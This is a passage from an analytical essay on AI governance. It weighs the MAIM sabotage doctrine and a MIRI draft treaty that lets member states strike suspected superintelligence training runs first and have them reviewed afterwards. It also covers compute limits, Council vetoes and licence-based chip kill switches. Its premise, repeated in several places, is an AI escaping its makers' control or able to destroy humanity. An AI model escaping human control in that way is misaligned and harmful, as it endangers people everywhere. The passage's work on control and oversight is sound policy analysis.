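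If MAIM is defence, the lack of a judge matters less, because R does not have to blame anyone. The argument from loss of control fits defence best, because an AI that escapes its makers' control endangers other countries even if its makers are decent. The argument from dominance fits less well, because it depends on what the leading government would choose to do with its power. The phrases "belligerent intentions" and "act of war" also imply blame. A state that wants to rely on defence alone has to show how the project endangers it without assuming that the other government is wicked.

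Arnold's cloud computing example is a good test. Suppose country N buys an enormous number of chips for a national cloud service. N's law permits this, no treaty forbids it, and the service has harmed nobody. Country R wrongly concludes that N has started a recursion and secretly disables N's data centre.

R can't justify this as punishment or a countermeasure, since N has done nothing wrong. It wasn't really defence either, because there was no danger. R can claim at most that its mistake was reasonable. People who injure someone because they mistakenly believe they are under attack may deserve no blame, but the injured person was still entitled to resist and has a strong claim to compensation.

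Under MAIM, a state could make a reasonable mistake on very little evidence. Suppose R's leaders think that domination by N would be 20 times as bad as all the expected downsides of sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. If sabotage were certain to work, then by a simple calculation they should act whenever they see more than a 5 per cent chance that N's project is dangerous. At that threshold, R would disable 19 harmless projects for each dangerous one. The worse the outcome leaders fear, the less evidence they need by this calculation, and they could fear almost anything from superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a project to be at risk if any one rival finds the danger unacceptable, so the most suspicious government would set the standard for everyone.

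N would also struggle to get compensation, because it cannot bring a claim against an unknown attacker. It may also blame and retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja count it as a strength that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who carried out the sabotage, since the risk alone is enough to deter, but this anonymity is a serious defect for review after the fact. A state that wanted to rely on defence could reduce the problem by admitting the sabotage and showing its evidence to a third party, though admitting it would also make retaliation more likely.

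Now suppose that R is right, and N's laboratory has started a recursion that its own engineers may be unable to control. The project is legal in N and has done no harm so far. Its legality gives N little protection, since no country can authorise its citizens to endanger people abroad. R's claim to be defending itself is much stronger here, but R must still explain why it has to act now. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years. That weakens the objection that sabotage would come too late, but it also weakens the claim that the danger is imminent, because R would have time to warn N, demand an inspection or ask other governments to examine the evidence. R could answer, as Israel did over Osirak, that its last good chance to act will pass long before the harm arrives. The Charter would be a further obstacle to using force, since the Charter's right of self-defence applies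 to an armed attack, and a laboratory losing control of its AI is not one.

Defence also justifies fewer steps on the escalation ladder than MAIM relies on. It could justify disabling the dangerous project if nothing milder would work and the danger was close enough, but not attacking N's other industries, because they are not the source of the harm. R would have trouble claiming defence against loss of control if it was running an equally risky project itself. It would then be protecting its place in the race as much as its people, and N could claim the same right to disable R's project.

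Even if R never carries out its threat, N may have to delay its cloud service, open it to foreign inspectors or leave it unprotected because R demands it. In Kant's terms, R claims the power to create new duties for an equal. A prior agreement would partly meet this objection. If N and R had both accepted the same limits, inspections and responses, as the superpowers accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, R would be enforcing a rule that N had helped to make. Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement. But countries outside the agreement would not have accepted its rules, and two powers that agreed to respect each other's projects could still threaten everyone else's.

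## A draft treaty that lets any member state act first and be reviewed later

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in Time magazine for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and should fear a breach of the ban more than a shooting war.

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty based on a similar idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It does not cite Yudkowsky's earlier essay. Unlike MAIM, the treaty would give states an agreed limit and a body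 to monitor it. It would also let any member attack a suspected project before anyone else had judged the evidence.

### The limits and the bodies that monitor them

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Members ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of 2025, took about three times as many.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
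- Anyone may carry out smaller runs freely.

Members must also keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where others can monitor it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the upper limit. At that rate, 1,000 would need about 12 days, and 10,000 just over a day.

A count of operations is much easier to check than whether AI systems are designing their successors without human help. But a training run can exceed the limit without being dangerous. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The drafters set it low because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, and because better algorithms keep letting developers do more with the same amount of computing.

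Article II deals with this uncertainty by requiring members to assume that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty's technical body can exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Without an exemption, members would have to assume that a ministry training a large translation model was pursuing superintelligence, and the draft gives the ministry no procedure for proving otherwise.

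The technical body tracks chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the limits. An Executive Council oversees it, and the Council's only members at first are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and approves inspections by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

### From a complaint to an attack

Under Article XI, any member may complain about another. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the complainant isn't satisfied, it can go to the Council, which may gather documents, order an inspection and decide whether the accused broke the treaty. The Council can then impose extra monitoring, make the accused give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

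In these cases the Council does much of the work of a common judge, and does it before anyone uses force. But Article XII does not make members wait for the Council. It lets each of them take what the draft calls Protective Actions, on the following conditions:

- **Evidence.** The member needs credible evidence that a state or other actor is carrying out forbidden activities aimed at superintelligence, or is about to.
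- **Last resort.** It must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, freezing assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may skip them in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations".
- **Means.** The action must be necessary and proportionate. It can range from hacking and seizing chips to military strikes, but may not serve to annex territory or change a government.
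- **Publicity.** The member must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, either at the start or as soon as security permits.
- **End.** It must stop once the coalition of members certifies that the activity has ended, once the target has given up or destroyed the chips, or once it decides for itself that the threat is over.
- **No reprisals.** Other members may not retaliate against a "measured" action that meets these conditions.
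- **Review.** The Council examines every action afterwards. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use its powers under Article XI against the attacker.

Because a member state must stop acting when the danger ends, its action is defence rather than punishment. The draft leaves punishment mainly to national law. Article IX requires each member to penalise researchers under its jurisdiction who do forbidden work, and the drafters suggest in a footnote that states might one day treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity.

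### A suspected run outside the treaty

Suppose country N has not joined the treaty and country R has. R's intelligence service reports that N has gathered 1,000 H100s and has just started a run that will exceed 10²⁴ operations. The case would proceed as follows:

1. The members have already fixed the limit. N had no say in it.
2. R judges the evidence. It may share its reports with the technical body, and the Council may ask N for information. But only members can make or answer complaints under Article XI, so N has no duty to reply and no right to be heard.
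3. R decides whether there is time for milder measures. The run will take about 12 days, while sanctions usually take months to have any effect, so R can easily call the case time-sensitive.
4. R chooses the means, attacks the data centre and publishes its reasons.
5. R may decide that the threat is over, or the coalition may certify it.
6. The Council reviews the attack. This is the first point at which anyone other than R has to judge the evidence.

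If N was only training a translation model, the Council could find against R and then restrict R's own AI work, take some of its hardware or call for sanctions. The draft's list of remedies is open-ended but does not include compensation for N, and N cannot bring a claim.

R also has less reason for urgency than it claims. A run of 10²⁴ operations would probably produce a model no more capable than many that anyone can already download. Even a run a thousand times larger would take about four months on 100,000 H100s, at the computing rate the drafters use. R would face a real emergency if it discovered a very large run in its last days, or if N had found a much more efficient way to train. R cannot infer either from a report that N has crossed the limit.

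### A suspect on the Council

Suppose the United States suspects China of a secret run. China, like any member, must answer the complaint within five days. If it denies the charge, the obvious next step is a challenge inspection, in which inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to step aside, so China, which is half of the Council, could block it.

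The accused's position therefore depends on its place in the treaty:

| Step | N, outside the treaty | An ordinary member | A Council member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and reply | Does not apply | Reply due in five days | Reply due in five days |
| Challenge inspection | N has no duty to admit inspectors | The Council can order it | The accused can block it |
| Finding of a violation | No procedure | The Council decides | The accused can block it |
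| Attack by another member | Allowed on credible evidence | Allowed on credible evidence | Allowed on credible evidence |

The same voting rule undermines the later review. If the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, the Council could condemn the attack only if both countries agreed. If the United States attacked N, it could veto any finding against itself. R has no such veto, so the review threatens only members without a seat on the Council. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions without defining the word. A generous reader might not count findings of fault as proactive, but the draft gives no other voting rule for them.

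The drafters accept unequal power to get both the United States and China to join, and they give each country its own means of checking the other. American inspectors would already be present at declared Chinese sites, and neither country may interfere with the other's satellites. These arrangements reduce the need for challenge inspections, but they help least with undeclared sites.

The UN Security Council also lets powerful states protect themselves with a veto, but that veto stops the Council from authorising force. Under the MIRI draft, a veto blocks an inspection that might show force to be unnecessary, and every member remains free to attack.

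The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model for challenge inspections, has a better rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. This rule would at least prevent an accused state from deciding whether it is inspected. It would not guarantee that governments request inspections, since no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

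### Force against states that never joined

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, so N cannot violate a limit it never accepted. The UN Charter prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it, so members cannot give one another a right to use force that the Charter denies them.

R must therefore rely on self-defence, which it could invoke with or without the treaty. Article XII cites the Charter's right of self-defence and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But a training run, like the Osirak reactor, is not an armed attack. A member may sincerely believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, but N can reply that its run is far too small to produce superintelligence.

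The precedents Scher and colleagues cite do not close this gap. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, and on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those were collective decisions. Stuxnet was a secret operation that no government defended as lawful. The American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 were open uses of force, and other governments disputed their legality. The drafters say that precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work, and these precedents do not show that it is lawful either.

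The treaty would change how other countries react. Its members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, even though protest is one of the few checks on a false claim of self-defence. They could still argue that an attack was not measured, but they would have given up some of their freedom to object before the facts were known.

Member states would have agreed to the limits and to the possibility of attack, which answers much of Kant's objection. But it would still be dangerous to let each state decide when the agreed conditions apply.

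Cyprus accepted a similar arrangement when it became independent in 1960. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's constitutional order, and if they could not agree on joint action, each reserved the right to act alone, solely to restore that order. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Its troops are still there, and lawyers still dispute whether the treaty allowed force at all. Unlike the Cyprus treaty, Article XII of the draft forbids permanent occupation, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could veto the certificate that would oblige it to stop.

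### A ruling after the hardware is gone

The drafters answer the complaint that review comes too late in two ways. They say that AI develops so fast that states may be unable to wait, although they chose deadlines of hours and days in the hope that states would wait. They also point out that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security. They think writing down the conditions for acting first is safer, because clear threats deter better and written limits make abuse harder.

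The second answer is partly right. Unlike the anonymous sabotage that MAIM permits, an attack under Article XII has a published limit, an identified attacker and stated conditions for stopping. N would know whom to blame and what R had claimed. But the fact that states will sometimes attack anyway is no reason to approve attacks in advance. A treaty could require the same publicity and restraint while leaving the attacker to defend its action under ordinary international law.

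A later ruling would be more useful here than it was after Osirak in one respect, because chips are replaceable. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so R could replace N's 1,000 for around $31 million. Money could not undo staff deaths, restore a lost model or recover evidence. Inspectors would want the code, data and records of the run to find out what N was training. A bomb might destroy all of them, and R would then benefit from having destroyed any proof that it was wrong.

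The treaty could reduce this problem by requiring the most reversible means that would work, as the International Law Commission does for countermeasures. Cutting a data centre's power or seizing its chips would leave more for a reviewer to examine than an airstrike would. The treaty could also require the attacker to deposit its evidence with the technical body before acting. That would take minutes and stop the attacker from improving its case afterwards.

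### Sanctions and the Security Council

Article XII treats sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps toward force, but in many cases they could replace it. Members could refuse to sell chips to N, which needs much less justification than destroying the chips it already has. The draft already presumes that members will deny such sales, and this would matter because one Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.

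The Security Council can go further by imposing binding sanctions and authorising force. N accepted that authority when it joined the United Nations, which gives a firmer basis for coercing N than a treaty it never signed. If the United States and China both supported the MIRI treaty, two of the five vetoes would no longer be an obstacle. The other three permanent members could still block action, and sanctions may fail even when everyone supports them. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions.

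If China were the suspect, it too could veto any measure in the Security Council. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that enforcement will be weak in this way and that little except reputation will bind the great powers. Finke suggests that if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, members could leave at four months' notice instead of attacking that country. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken. The agreement would last five years and could be extended by two.

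The MIRI draft has no end date. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its larger chip clusters, and it remains open to attack afterwards. This stops a guilty member from escaping judgment by withdrawing, which Kantians would count as an advantage, but it also prevents a state from fully taking back its consent. Finke's exit avoids that problem and spares the outsider, but it restarts the race that the agreement was meant to stop. Which is worse depends on how dangerous the race is, and an easy exit is reckless if the drafters are right about extinction.

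### Chips that several states can switch off

Force would matter less if members could stop one another's chips without destroying them. The MIRI draft allows for chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely, and its commentary mentions switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how such controls might work. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that checks for a signed licence, and would stop working when the licence expired.

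If a chip's licence needs a signature from only one major state, the chip stops only when all of them refuse, but if every state must sign, any one of them can stop it. Suppose two states hold the keys and make independent mistakes at the rates used earlier, each wrongly blaming an innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time and recognising a guilty one 70 per cent of the time. If either can stop the chips, they shut down an innocent third country's chips nearly 10 per cent of the time and miss a guilty country 9 per cent of the time. If both must agree, they shut down an innocent country's chips 0.25 per cent of the time and miss a guilty one 51 per cent of the time. Requiring both to agree is useless when one of them is the suspect, because it will keep signing for its own chips.

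The first arrangement has a different weakness. A state that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign for everyone else's and gain an enormous lead. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when the states cannot agree on new ones. But with only three members, two could combine against the third. They also suggest always allowing some small or previously approved computations, so that a hospital, for example, could keep using its existing model while governments argued about a training run.

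A lapsed licence is easy to renew, so a tribunal could review the decision and restore the chips. It could not do so if a switch had disabled them permanently, though the switch would still kill fewer people than a bomb. Members would also have accepted the switch beforehand. N would have accepted it only if it bought chips that contained one, and its older chips could not be disabled this way.

Between the two great powers, quick detection might deter cheating even without a switch. Aarne and Petrie compare keeping an agreement, whose value they set at 1, with breaking it and restarting the race. Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first to cheat wins if it does not. Losing counts as zero. Cheating does not pay if

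W × (1 − d) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state should keep the agreement unless cheating gives it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent. Fast detection keeps a cheater's chance of winning close to one half, because the other side can start racing almost at once. In this model, the penalty for cheating is that the other side stops holding back, which requires no attack or ruling. This penalty would do little to deter a government that valued victory much more highly or thought catastrophe unlikely.

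Most of this technology does not exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, though one kind of secure processor might take less than two years to design and test and could then be added to existing chips. They argue that physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology. Under the MIRI draft, a Council member can veto challenge inspections, so unless it lost that veto, inspections would work against it only at sites it had declared.
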